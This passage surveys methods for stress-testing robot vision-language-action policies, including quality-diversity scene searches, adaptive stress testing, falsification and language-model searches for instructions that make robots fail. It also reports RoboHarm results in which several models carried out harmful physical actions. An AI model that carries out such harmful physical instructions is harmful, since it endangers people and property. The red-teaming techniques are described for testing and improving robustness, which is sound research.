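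MAP-Elites, a standard algorithm for finding varied failures, stores scenes in a grid whose cells represent different combinations of features. It picks a saved scene, changes it slightly at random and tests the robot in the new scene. It saves the new scene if the matching cell is empty or if the robot does worse than in the scene already there. A small change to a scene saved in one cell can produce a failure that belongs in another, so saved scenes help the search find new kinds of failure.

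Random generation can fill such a grid poorly. Nikolaidis gives the example of the average distance between objects. If a program places many objects at random, the average distance comes out much the same each time, and the program will almost never produce a scene with all the objects crowded together or pushed far apart.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used MAP-Elites to test robots that infer a human operator's goal and help achieve it. They report that MAP-Elites explored the possible scenarios more effectively than random simulation or ordinary optimisation. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) added a surrogate model and needed fewer simulations. In the general method that Nikolaidis describes, the program fills a provisional archive using the surrogate's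 predictions, runs a sample of those scenes in the simulator, and retrains the surrogate on the results.

### How Q-DEG searches for different failures

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to VLAs in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. Their method, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction fixed and varies 25 numbers that describe the scene, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colour of the table.

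1. An optimiser called CMA-ES draws eight scenes from a bell-shaped probability distribution over the 25 numbers, centred at first on the normal scene.
2. A repair program moves objects as little as possible to keep the instruction true. If the instruction mentions the bowl next to the plate, the bowl has to stay near the plate.
3. The policy attempts each scene four times. The failure score is the share of attempts that fail, but a scene in which all four fail scores zero.
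4. The program records the activity in the policy's last internal layer before the action output, at the start of each rollout. It compresses this to two numbers, which assign the scene to a cell in a grid of 100 by 100.
5. CMA-ES receives a reward for each scene and shifts its distribution towards the scenes with the highest rewards. The cycle then starts again.

The reward is the failure score minus the cell's threshold, with a further deduction if the scene needed repair. Each threshold starts at zero. When a scene scores above it, the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference.

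Suppose a scene falls in an empty cell and the policy fails three times out of four. The reward is 0.75, and the cell's threshold rises to 0.075. A second scene in that cell with the same score earns 0.675. After ten such scenes, the threshold is about 0.49, so an eleventh earns only 0.26. CMA-ES would then get a larger reward, 0.50, for a scene in an empty cell where the policy fails just two times out of four. If no scene in a batch earns a positive reward, the search restarts from the scene with the highest failure rate in a randomly chosen cell of the archive.

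The grid separates scenes by the policy's internal response at the start, before anything has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues plausibly expect different responses to lead to different behaviour, but two scenes in distant cells could still end in the same missed grasp. The compression to two numbers also keeps only about half of the variation in the original activity.

### Why Q-DEG leaves out scenes that always fail

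Zhao and colleagues want scenes in which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The successes show that the scene isn't impossible for every robot, as it might be if the policy always failed. They are also needed for training, because Zhao and colleagues retrain each policy on its own successes in difficult scenes.

With only four attempts, the search can misclassify a scene. A policy with a 90 per cent chance of failure in a scene will fail all four attempts about two times in three, and the search will then treat a serious weakness as an impossible task. A policy with only a 5 per cent chance of failure will fail at least once in four attempts nearly one time in five, and the search will then classify the scene as difficult.

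Nevertheless, a search that can reach extreme conditions needs some such filter. Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing every parameter evenly from its full permitted range. In 3,200 rollouts across 800 scenes, this found no scenes in which π0-FAST sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. It found an average of 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. Most of the scenes were so far from normal that the policies failed every time.

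### What Q-DEG found

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler methods on LIBERO's spatial suite, giving each method 3,200 rollouts. One of the simpler methods drew random scenes close to the normal ones, and the other used CMA-ES to maximise failures without rewarding variety. All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which a policy sometimes failed.

Plain CMA-ES found about as many of these scenes as Q-DEG did on the two weaker policies, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG's scenes were more varied for every policy, as measured by using a separate vision model to compare their opening images. On π0.5, the strongest policy, Q-DEG also found the most scenes. This fits the idea of stepping stones, in which a varied set of starting points may help the search reach more failures when they are harder to find.

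The team then set aside a fifth of each method's scenes and ran the original policies in them again. The table shows the policies' success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Normal scenes | Scenes from random draws | Scenes from plain CMA-ES | Scenes from Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 54.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |
| π0.5 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 55.0 | 38.0 |

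Q-DEG's scenes were the hardest only for π0.5. For π0-FAST they were much easier than the random scenes, so variety came with some loss of difficulty.

A scene qualified if a policy failed at least one of four attempts in it, so no policy could have succeeded in more than 75 per cent of the original attempts. When π0.5 ran again in the scenes from random draws, it succeeded in 77.4 per cent of attempts. Some of those scenes had evidently qualified through bad luck, which is a reason to rerun any failure before adding it to an archive.

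The retraining results suggest that varied failures are useful to developers. Zhao and colleagues averaged success over the normal scenes and the three difficult sets. Training on Q-DEG's scenes raised this average from 52.2 to 56.1 per cent for π0-FAST, from 61.4 to 79.2 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and from 67.2 to 80.9 per cent for π0.5. Training on scenes from plain CMA-ES gave 45.5, 64.8 and 79.1 per cent respectively, so the advantage of variety was small for π0.5. Success in the normal scenes fell by 2 to 7 points after training with Q-DEG. The π0.5 retrained with Q-DEG also did best on a real arm, where each version made 20 attempts at each of two tasks.

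### Searching for the worst conditions

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used CMA-ES for the narrower purpose of finding the conditions most likely to make a policy fail. They searched three kinds of change separately: the rotation of an important object, described by three angles; the position, spread and brightness of a point of light; and the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the tabletop.

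A search based on pass or fail alone has little to go on while the policy is still succeeding, because every success looks the same. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the robot's movements with those it makes in the unchanged scene. The quantity that the search maximises is

−Σ cos(*A*ᵢ clean, *A*ᵢ changed) + *λ* · [failure],

where *A*ᵢ is the movement at step *i*, and [failure] is 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. The cosine is 1 when the two movements point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so the total increases as the robot departs from its usual path. An unusual path can still lead to success, however. For this reason *λ* is a large number, which makes an actual failure count for more than any detour.

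CMA-ES draws ten settings, runs the policy in them, moves its distribution towards those that scored highest, and repeats this 50 times. This produces a distribution of bad settings instead of a single worst one. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that failed, averaged over four LIBERO suites.

| Change | π0.5, random settings | π0.5, after search | OpenVLA, random settings | OpenVLA, after search |
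|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated object | 35.0 | 86.0 | 56.0 | 83.0 |
| Light | 5.0 | 12.0 | 38.0 | 63.0 |
| Picture on the table | 12.0 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 71.0 |

With no changes to the scene, π0.5 failed in 4.0 per cent of rollouts and OpenVLA in 23.5 per cent. π0.5 also did far better under random rotations, but the two policies did about equally badly under the worst ones. A buyer who compared them only under the worst rotations would miss a large difference under more typical ones. By contrast, even a dedicated search found few lighting settings that caused problems for π0.5.

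Liu and colleagues also checked how narrow the bad conditions were by widening the distribution that the search had found. For π0.5 on the spatial suite, the worst rotations caused failure in 98 per cent of rollouts. With a distribution ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18 per cent, the same as for random rotations. They conclude that VLAs are vulnerable to specific configurations and not simply to variation in general. The size of the fall supports a vulnerability to specific configurations, but ordinary variation also matters, because random rotations raised π0.5's failure rate from 4 to 35 per cent across the four suites.

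The search could turn an object to any angle, and the formula does not check whether the task remains possible. Some of the failures may therefore be due more to the scene than to the policy. After Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on examples from the search, its failure rate under the worst rotations fell from 85.8 to 56.8 per cent, which suggests that a good share of the original failures were avoidable. They also showed that all three kinds of change could cause failures on a real arm.

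### What each score rewards

The three methods can score the same scene differently. Suppose a search has found ten scenes with a mug near the edge of a tabletop, all in one Q-DEG cell, and the policy failed three times out of four in each. The search could next run an eleventh scene of this kind, a scene with the mug partly hidden behind a box, or one with the mug wedged upside down. The table shows how each method would score these three options late in a run, assuming accurate predictions and leaving out Eva-VLA's smaller reward for unusual movements.

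| Scene | Chance of failure | FATE-VLA | Q-DEG | Eva-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug at the edge again | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.75*λ* |
| Mug behind a box | 0.50 | 0.58 | **0.50** | 0.50*λ* |
| Mug upside down | 1.00 | **0.93** | 0 | ***λ*** |

The example assumes that the edge scene is the nearest to FATE-VLA's earlier tests, the box is the farthest and the upside-down mug is halfway between. FATE-VLA and Eva-VLA both favour the mug. FATE-VLA would then test other likely failures, with a small preference for distant ones, while Eva-VLA would narrow its distribution around the mug's worst angles. Q-DEG chooses the box because it already has many edge scenes and discards the mug scene, in which the policy always fails. This avoids wasted effort if the mug is impossible to grasp, but it misses the most serious of the three weaknesses if a better policy could grasp it.

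A search can find both many failures and different kinds of failure, and the way a tester describes the scenes can matter as much as the score. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) tested software for robots whose tool must pivot around a fixed point, as in keyhole surgery. Random tests in a space built around the movements this constraint allows found six failure patterns, even though they produced fewer failures than random tests in ordinary coordinates. A genetic search, which builds new tests from promising earlier ones, found all seven patterns in that same space and had the highest hit rate.

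None of the three VLA methods scores how much harm a failure does. In Eva-VLA, the "worst case" is the condition that makes failure most likely, so missing a cup gets the same bonus as knocking it to the floor. A search for harmful failures would need a score that includes severity, perhaps based on logs like RoboLab's.

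## How are failing wordings and failing sequences of events found?

Scene searches such as Q-DEG make all their changes before the robot moves. Some failures depend on events during the rollout, such as a knock to the table as the gripper opens, and others depend on how a person words the instruction. Both kinds of failure need different search methods, because a sequence of events has far more possible versions than a starting scene, and a sentence has no numbers for an optimiser to adjust.

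### The likeliest path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing, the method of Lee and colleagues, builds up a failure one step at a time in a simulator. At each step, the search chooses a disturbance, which is anything in the environment that chance would normally decide, such as a gust of wind or the movement of a pedestrian. A probability model gives the likelihood of each disturbance. The search looks for the sequence of disturbances that will

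maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the simulation ends in failure.

Here *s*ᵢ is the state of the simulation at step *i*, and *p*(*x*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) is the probability of disturbance *x*ᵢ in that state.

The search uses reinforcement learning: it learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability to the total reward. This logarithm is negative, so an improbable disturbance lowers the total more than a likely one. At the end, the search adds a large bonus if the system failed and otherwise subtracts the miss distance, a measure of how far the system was from failing. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing sequence with the highest total is also the most likely.

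In an invented example, a robot puts a mug on a table in three steps. At each step, the table receives no push (probability 0.79), a nudge (0.20) or a hard knock (0.01). The policy fails if the mug falls off. The bonus for failure is 100, and the miss distance is the number of centimetres between the mug and the edge.

| Events | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
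| Nothing, nothing, nothing | 0.493 | −0.7 | Mug stops 12 cm from the edge | −12.7 |
| Nothing, nothing, nudge | 0.125 | −2.1 | Mug stops 5 cm from the edge | −7.1 |
| Nothing, nothing, hard knock | 0.006 | −5.1 | Mug falls | 94.9 |
| Nothing, nudge, nudge | 0.032 | −3.5 | Mug falls | **96.5** |

Two of the paths end in failure. The path with two nudges is about five times as likely as the one with a hard knock, so it gets the higher reward. The miss distance helps the search find that path. A single nudge doesn't make the mug fall, but it gets a higher reward than no push at all, which steers the search toward a second nudge. If every success carried the same penalty, the undisturbed path would get a higher reward than the single nudge, and the reward would steer the search away from the failure.

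### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres. Each simulated pilot flew as originally intended until five seconds after a first instruction, then obeyed it. For encounters between two aircraft, the probabilities of these manoeuvres came from a model based on radar data for all US airspace.

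According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator was too complicated for the search to control everything explicitly. The search therefore chose seeds, the numbers that determine what a random number generator produces. The same seeds always recreate the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation, and engineers could replay any failure. Lee and colleagues chose the seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences tried so far as branches of a tree. It divides further runs between the branches with the best rewards and those it has rarely explored.

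The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none in 100 two-aircraft encounters.

In one of the failures, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot then obeyed an instruction to climb, but by then that aircraft was below the other. ACAS X reversed its instruction too late to keep them apart. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. It told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they came closer together without separating vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without being told where to look.

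The 18 per cent is the hit rate of a search that began from starting positions Lee and colleagues chose as likely to lead to a near-collision, and that then made the pilots' manoeuvres as troublesome as it could. By comparison, random simulation of 75 million encounters with a later prototype produced near-collisions in about 4 of every 10,000.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X side by side with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace, using the same seeds and rewarding the search when only one of them failed. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting encounters. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of the 27,000 paths, and TCAS alone failed in 39. These paths came from 10 starting encounters for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, which are the more informative counts because several paths share a starting encounter. Both comparisons agree with the finding from random simulation that ACAS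 X is safer overall, but the individual paths show where it is worse. For example, ACAS X waits longer before alerting pilots, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

Finding the most likely failure depends on having an accurate probability model. Some near-collisions in simulation happened because a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues note that these manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out. A search that rewards likely disturbances will tend to select events whose probability the model overstates. This could be a serious problem for household robots, because testers are unlikely to have records of how often people bump into tables that compare with the national radar records for aircraft.

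### Turning a requirement into a number

For two aircraft, the miss distance is the distance between them. A household task can have several requirements, some of them about timing. In falsification, testers write these requirements in a formal language such as signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities may change over time. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) use signal temporal logic in *SPECOLA* to monitor robot policies in simulators. In one of their examples, a robot has to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer while every contact force on the robot stays below 140 newtons.

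A few rules convert such a requirement into a number called the robustness score:

- A limit gives the margin that remains. With a limit of 140 newtons, a force of 110 scores 30 and a force of 150 scores −10.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, because a single violation breaks the requirement.
- "At some point" takes the highest score over the period.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores.
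- "Not" reverses the sign.

The score is positive if the robot met the requirement and negative if it did not. Its size shows how close the rollout came to the opposite result.

Falsification searches for conditions that lower this number. Suppose a tester places the bowl at different distances from the cabinet and records the highest contact force each time. The figures are invented.

| Distance from the cabinet | Highest force | Pass or fail | Robustness score |
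|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 60 N | Pass | 80 |
| 15 cm | 90 N | Pass | 50 |
| 10 cm | 125 N | Pass | 15 |

The robot passes all three tests, so the pass or fail results alone don't show which test to try next. Eva-VLA addressed this problem by measuring how far the robot's movements departed from its usual ones. The robustness score falls as the bowl gets closer to the cabinet, which suggests trying 7 cm next. The score also measures how close the robot comes to breaking the requirement, whereas an unusual movement may be harmless.

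The score can mislead a search when a requirement combines quantities with different units. If the drawer is 0.02 metres inside its limit and the force is 15 newtons below its limit, the "and" rule gives a score of 0.02. The search will then concentrate on the drawer, even if the force is closer to causing a failure. Testers can avoid this by rescaling the quantities first, or by scoring each requirement separately, as Mensah and Kress-Gazit do. To score a requirement, testers need the values of its quantities, which are much easier to get in a simulator than on a real robot.

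According to Lee and colleagues, falsification usually looks for the failure with the lowest robustness score, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. In the mug example, a falsification search that scored the force of the impact might select the hard knock over the two nudges. Falsification is therefore better suited to finding how badly a policy can fail, as long as the score reflects harm. A force of 150 newtons against a cabinet gets the same score as one against a hand unless the tester sets separate limits.

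### Finding instructions that cause failures

An instruction can't be adjusted numerically the way an object's position can, so searches over instructions usually rely on a language model to write new wordings. The robot's failures then guide what the model writes next.

Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* that LIBERO's training data contain many demonstrations of each task but only one instruction. A policy may therefore learn to respond to the wording of that instruction rather than its meaning. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues found in *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* that small changes in sentence structure could cut OpenVLA's success rate on ten LIBERO tasks by more than 50 per cent.

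An early search method came from *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. Karnik and colleagues wanted varied instructions that a robot could reasonably be expected to follow. The scene has to contain whatever the task requires, and the task has to be within the scope of the robot's training. Srikanth and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop:

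1. A vision-language model receives a picture of the scene and some example instructions, and writes several sets of new ones.
2. The program keeps the set whose sentences differ most from each other in meaning, as measured by another language model.
3. The robot attempts each instruction several times.
4. The instructions that caused the most failures become the examples for the next round.

When a search is rewarded only for making the robot fail, it can produce instructions that don't sound like how people speak. For a robot that has to push a Coke can, Srikanth and colleagues consider the instruction "spot the red and white can lying flat and push it with precision" unrealistic.

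In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a program that writes the instructions. The program earns a reward when an instruction makes the robot fail in simulation. With ordinary reinforcement learning, such a program often finds a few wordings that cause failures and repeats them, a problem known as mode collapse. Tong and colleagues reduce the repetition by changing how they calculate the value of an unfinished sentence. According to Failure First's summary of the paper, they average the results of the possible continuations, whereas ordinary methods favour the best one.

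Suppose the opening "Retrieve" can lead to four instructions, one of which always makes the robot fail while the other three never do. The opening "Carefully" can lead to four that each cause failure 80 per cent of the time. A program that scores each opening by the highest failure rate among its instructions gives "Retrieve" 1.0 and "Carefully" 0.8, so it writes the same "Retrieve" instruction again and again. If it uses the average failure rate instead, the scores are 0.25 and 0.8, so it chooses "Carefully" and has four useful wordings to vary.

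Failure First also describes three checks that keep the wordings faithful to the task. The program rejects any text that is not a properly formed English instruction, is longer than 50 words, or scores below 0.6 for similarity in meaning to the original instruction.

Tong and colleagues tested π0 and OpenVLA and report that the search reduced the average success rate from 93.33 to 5.85 per cent. Failure First separately reports a fall from 76.50 to 6.25 per cent for OpenVLA.

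These are very large falls, but an instruction can score as similar to the original and still describe a different task. "Open the left drawer" and "open the right drawer" are nearly identical sentences with different goals. One example in Failure First takes an instruction to put milk in a basket and adds requirements to turn the carton the right way and leave nearby objects undisturbed. A person could easily follow the longer instruction, so a robot that drops the milk has a real weakness, but the added requirements make the instruction more than a paraphrase.

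### Ordinary rephrasing and deliberate search

Like any result of a failure search, the 5.85 per cent does not measure how well a policy handles the wordings that people normally use. Srikanth and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase LIBERO instructions without any feedback from the robot, and compared these rephrasings with instructions from embodied red teaming and from Q-DIG, their own search method.

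Q-DIG applies quality diversity to language. For each of eight styles, including slang, unnecessary adverbs and step-by-step directions, it keeps the instruction with the highest value of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the robot's success rate. This value is greatest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails, so Q-DIG, like Q-DEG, leaves out tests that may be impossible.

The table shows success rates in per cent on ten tasks, using instructions that the policies had not trained on, apart from the originals.

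| Source of the instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 97.4 | 96.8 | 77.0 |
| Rephrasing without a search | 90.3 | 90.7 | 28.2 |
| Embodied red teaming | 66.2 | 62.3 | 18.1 |
| Q-DIG | 63.9 | 67.5 | 33.7 |

For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, simple rephrasing lowered success by six or seven points, while the searches lowered it by about 30. Both policies handle most new wordings but have weaknesses that a search can find. Rephrasing alone lowered GR00T's success by almost 49 points, so a tester could have discovered its sensitivity to wording without a search. The comparison between policies is not completely even, because Srikanth and colleagues gave Q-DIG twice as many rounds against π0.5, which was harder to make fail.

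All ten tasks start from the same scene, so a policy has to use the instruction to know which one to perform. Srikanth and colleagues found that on other LIBERO suites, policies could identify the task from the image alone, which is consistent with the result of the random-letters test in *LIBERO-PRO*. A search over wordings should therefore start with a check that the policy responds to language at all.

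Srikanth and colleagues also asked 40 people to rank the instructions by how human they sounded. Q-DIG had the best average rank, 1.67, compared with 2.10 for simple rephrasing and 2.24 for embodied red teaming. When people rated each instruction separately, Q-DIG did significantly better than embodied red teaming but not significantly better than simple rephrasing. So at least some of the failures Q-DIG finds come from instructions that people might use.

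The evidence that Q-DIG finds more varied instructions than the other two methods is mixed. On LIBERO, its instructions covered 97 per cent of the eight styles, while each of the others covered about a third. But only Q-DIG was designed to cover those styles. When measured by overlap in wording, all three methods' instructions were about equally varied.

In a small test on a real arm, the policy succeeded in pushing a can in nine of ten attempts with the original instruction. With four instructions that Q-DIG had found in simulation, it succeeded 0, 8, 5 and 10 times out of ten. In simulation, the same four had produced 4, 7, 4 and 10 successes. Ten attempts are too few to estimate each success rate precisely, but a fall from nine successes to none is very unlikely to be chance. After the policy was trained on demonstrations paired with other Q-DIG instructions, it succeeded seven times out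 of ten with the instruction that had failed every time.

### Searching for harm

Like the scene searches, the searches over instructions don't account for how much harm a failure does. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches specifically for harmful failures. It leaves the instruction unchanged and adds one object to an ordinary LIBERO scene to create a risk. It places the object where the robot is likely to move or reach, then uses the robot's path in each rollout to adjust the object's position for the next. The robot can still complete its original task safely.

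Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs on several kinds of harm, including damage to the robot and to its surroundings. Within ten rounds of adjustment, the search found positions that led to unsafe behaviour in an average of 64.9 to 95.5 per cent of rollouts (the hit rate), depending on the policy. Harm that required a single event was easiest to cause, with an average hit rate above 95 per cent. The average was 66.1 per cent for harm that required two events in a particular order.

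OpenVLA, the weakest of the six policies at ordinary tasks, had the lowest figure, and π0.5 had the highest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA caused less harm when two events had to happen in order partly because its basic performance is poor. Its low figure does not mean that it is more careful. Most of the unsafe behaviour across the six policies occurred while the robot was completing or attempting its task, so a policy that does less of its task may also cause less harm.

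RoboHarm tests for a different danger, that a robot will follow a harmful instruction. It has five dangerous tasks, such as putting a power bank in water, each with one fixed wording, according to the technology news site Digital Trends. Three models attempted every task 20 times on the same type of two-armed robot, and human reviewers judged the results.

| Model | Refused on safety grounds, out of 100 | Completed the harmful action, out of 100 |
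|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 20 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 0 | 6 |

Claude refused to stab a baby doll in all 20 trials of that task and never refused any of the other four tasks. MolmoAct2 completed the fewest harmful actions, but it cannot refuse in words, so its failures cannot count as safety decisions. Like OpenVLA's failures in *RedVLA*, they can look like caution when the model was unable to do the task.

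RoboHarm is a fixed suite, so its results can be compared across models more directly than those of *RedVLA*, in which the search adjusts the hazard for each policy. However, RoboHarm covers only five sentences. Claude refused the doll instruction in all 20 attempts, which puts its true refusal rate for that instruction above about 83 per cent, using the same 95 per cent interval as before. This result does not establish a similar rate for other wordings of the same request.

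## Does adaptive testing save trials on real robots?

Adaptive testing can save trials on a real robot, but the savings are modest and the evidence is limited. The most direct evidence comes from Liao and colleagues, who report 20 to 40 per cent fewer trials. They got this figure by replaying recorded trials, which leaves out some of the overhead of running a search on a live robot.

### What a real trial costs

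Every attempt on hardware takes time and wears the motors. It also needs a person's attention if it leaves the scene in a state the robot cannot recover from, as *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) points out. According to *AutoEval*, comparing OpenVLA with other policies took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human work. Few testers can run that many trials, and Liao and colleagues say that researchers usually run fewer than 15 per task. Q-DEG's search in simulation, by contrast, used 3,200 rollouts.

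Real robots also change while people test them. *AutoEval* put one policy through 450 trials of opening a drawer, and its scores fell after about eight hours, probably because the motors had overheated. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After the laboratory was reorganised, the policy failed all eight attempts from the same starting arrangements.

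This kind of drift can mislead an adaptive search. The surrogate model treats each score as evidence about the condition being tested, so if the motors overheat while the search is testing one corner of the table, the model will predict that the corner is difficult. Testing in random order spreads the effect of the heat over all the conditions.

Testers can also reduce the human work each trial takes instead of running fewer trials. *AutoEval* uses a second learned policy to reset the scene and a classifier to judge success. It ran about 850 rollouts in 24 hours with only three human interventions. At that rate, it could run every condition of one of Liao and colleagues' tasks in a day, making a search unnecessary. But it does not support controlled changes to the camera, lighting or table.

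Newer systems try other ways to reduce the work of resetting. *ScaleEvals* (2026) uses acrylic barriers to keep objects within reach, so the robot can keep acting without resets. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) plans a reset from whatever state the policy has left behind. It also notes that shared test sites such as RoboDojo's allow more trials but do not reduce the work each one takes, because a person still takes part.

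### Choosing the most informative test

To choose the tests that would improve their map of performance most, Liao and colleagues need a surrogate that estimates its own uncertainty. One type they tried, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions lead to similar scores. It measures the similarity of two conditions *x* and *x*′ as

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *σ*² exp(−*r*²), where *r*² = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² / *ℓ*ᵢ².

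Here *σ*² is the uncertainty before any tests, expressed as a variance. Each factor, such as table height, has its own length *ℓ*ᵢ, which the program estimates from the results. If the length is short, a small change in that factor can change the score a lot.

After one test at *x*₁, the remaining variance at another condition *x* is

*σ*² − *k*(*x*, *x*₁)² / (*σ*² + noise).

With *σ*² = 1 and noise of 0.1, the variance falls to 0.09 at the tested condition and to 0.45 at *r* = 0.5, but stays at almost 1 at *r* = 2. The simplest acquisition rule selects the condition with the largest remaining variance, so the next test would be far from the first.

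The score from the first test does not appear in this formula, so the remaining uncertainty is the same whether the test succeeds or fails. Scores affect the choice of the next test only by changing the estimated lengths. The rule therefore works much like adaptive random testing, which spreads tests out, but the rule can also learn which differences between conditions matter.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) looks for tests that would settle a disagreement between models. It works well with a deep ensemble, a surrogate made up of several neural networks that train on the same results from different random starting values. Liao and colleagues used four. The BALD score is

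information(*x*) = *H*[average of the predictions] − average of *H*[each prediction],

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For a pass or fail result, entropy is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when the chances are equal. The figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Chance of success predicted by the four networks (%) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Information |
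|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the centre | 95, 95, 95, 95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Mug on a slippery mat | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mug in the far corner | 95, 95, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | **0.71** |

The average prediction is 50 per cent for both the mat and the corner, so a rule based on total uncertainty would rate them equally. But every network predicts 50 per cent for the mat, so BALD calculates that another attempt there would provide no information. Two of the networks' predictions for the corner must be badly wrong, and a test there will help to show which two.

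Liao and colleagues also tried two rules for choosing tests based on how informative they would be about other conditions. The first picks the test expected to leave the least uncertainty across the whole space of conditions. The second, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), picks the test expected to give the most information about the result at another condition chosen at random. The researchers rejected a rule that gives extra weight to conditions where the policy does badly, partly because it would neglect the other conditions.

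### How many trials the search saved

The team fine-tuned π0 to perform three tasks with a UR5e robot arm: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a green block inside. The training demonstrations covered two quarters of the table, two of the three table heights and two of the three camera positions. The tests covered the whole table and all three heights and camera positions. Operators gave partial credit, with a maximum score of 2, 3 or 6 depending on the task.

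Their 2,331 trials, at about a minute each, covered every condition the arm could reach: 804 for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. When a search later selected a condition, the program looked up the recorded score instead of moving the robot. Each search started with 30 random conditions and had a budget of 100. Random testing also had a surrogate, so both methods produced a map the team could compare with the full record.

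The main measure was root mean squared error, the typical gap between predicted and recorded scores, weighted toward large gaps. By this measure, the searches typically matched random testing's best result with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Their results also varied less from run to run, which is useful because testers can usually do only one run. Liao and colleagues still call random testing a strong baseline, and most but not all search variants matched or beat it.

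The saving was larger, 50 to 65 trials, by a measure that also scores how well a surrogate estimates its uncertainty. If random testing was at its best after 100 trials, the searches matched it after 35 to 50, including 30 random ones. The other 5 to 20 well-chosen tests seem too few to explain the whole gain. Part of it may come from a better surrogate, because random testing always used a Gaussian process, while some of the searches used other surrogates.

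A deep ensemble with BALD was the best combination overall. Liao and colleagues identified it by comparing the methods on these same three tasks, so it may not be the best for another robot.

The replay also treats the policy as nearly deterministic, because each condition has only one recorded score. Liao and colleagues report that the policy behaved consistently when they repeated a condition. Yet every method's prediction error levelled off above zero, and they list randomness in the policy as one possible reason. A less consistent policy would need several trials per condition, which would quickly use up a budget of 100.

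Running 20 to 40 fewer trials would save 20 to 40 minutes if each trial takes a minute, but between four and a half and nine hours at Pantograph's pace of more than 13 minutes per trial.

### The cost of changing the set-up

With random testing, the tester can draw all the conditions in advance and run them in the most convenient order, a practical advantage that the replay does not measure. The experiment by Liao and colleagues has nine combinations of table height and camera position. A tester with 100 random conditions could sort them by combination and change the set-up only eight times.

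A search that needed 70 trials could sort its 30 random starting conditions in the same way, but it would have to choose the other 40 one at a time. If it changed the height or camera as often as random choices do, about eight times in nine, those 40 trials would add about 36 changes. The search would save 30 one-minute trials, but it would still take longer overall if each change took more than 50 seconds.

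*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes such costs in the acquisition rule. It aims to estimate how well several policies perform several tasks when there is no time to test every policy on every task. The surrogate model predicts the distribution of results for each policy-task pair. It uses the wording of the instructions to relate tasks, so a result for opening a drawer could inform the prediction for closing it.

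The rule divides the information expected from a test, calculated much as in BALD, by the cost of switching to it. If testing another policy on the current task costs 1 unit and moving to a new task costs 3, the search moves only when a test on the new task is expected to yield more than three times as much information. In the experiments, a run cost 0.5 units and a change of task or robot cost between 1 and 3. The search ran three trials each time it selected a pair.

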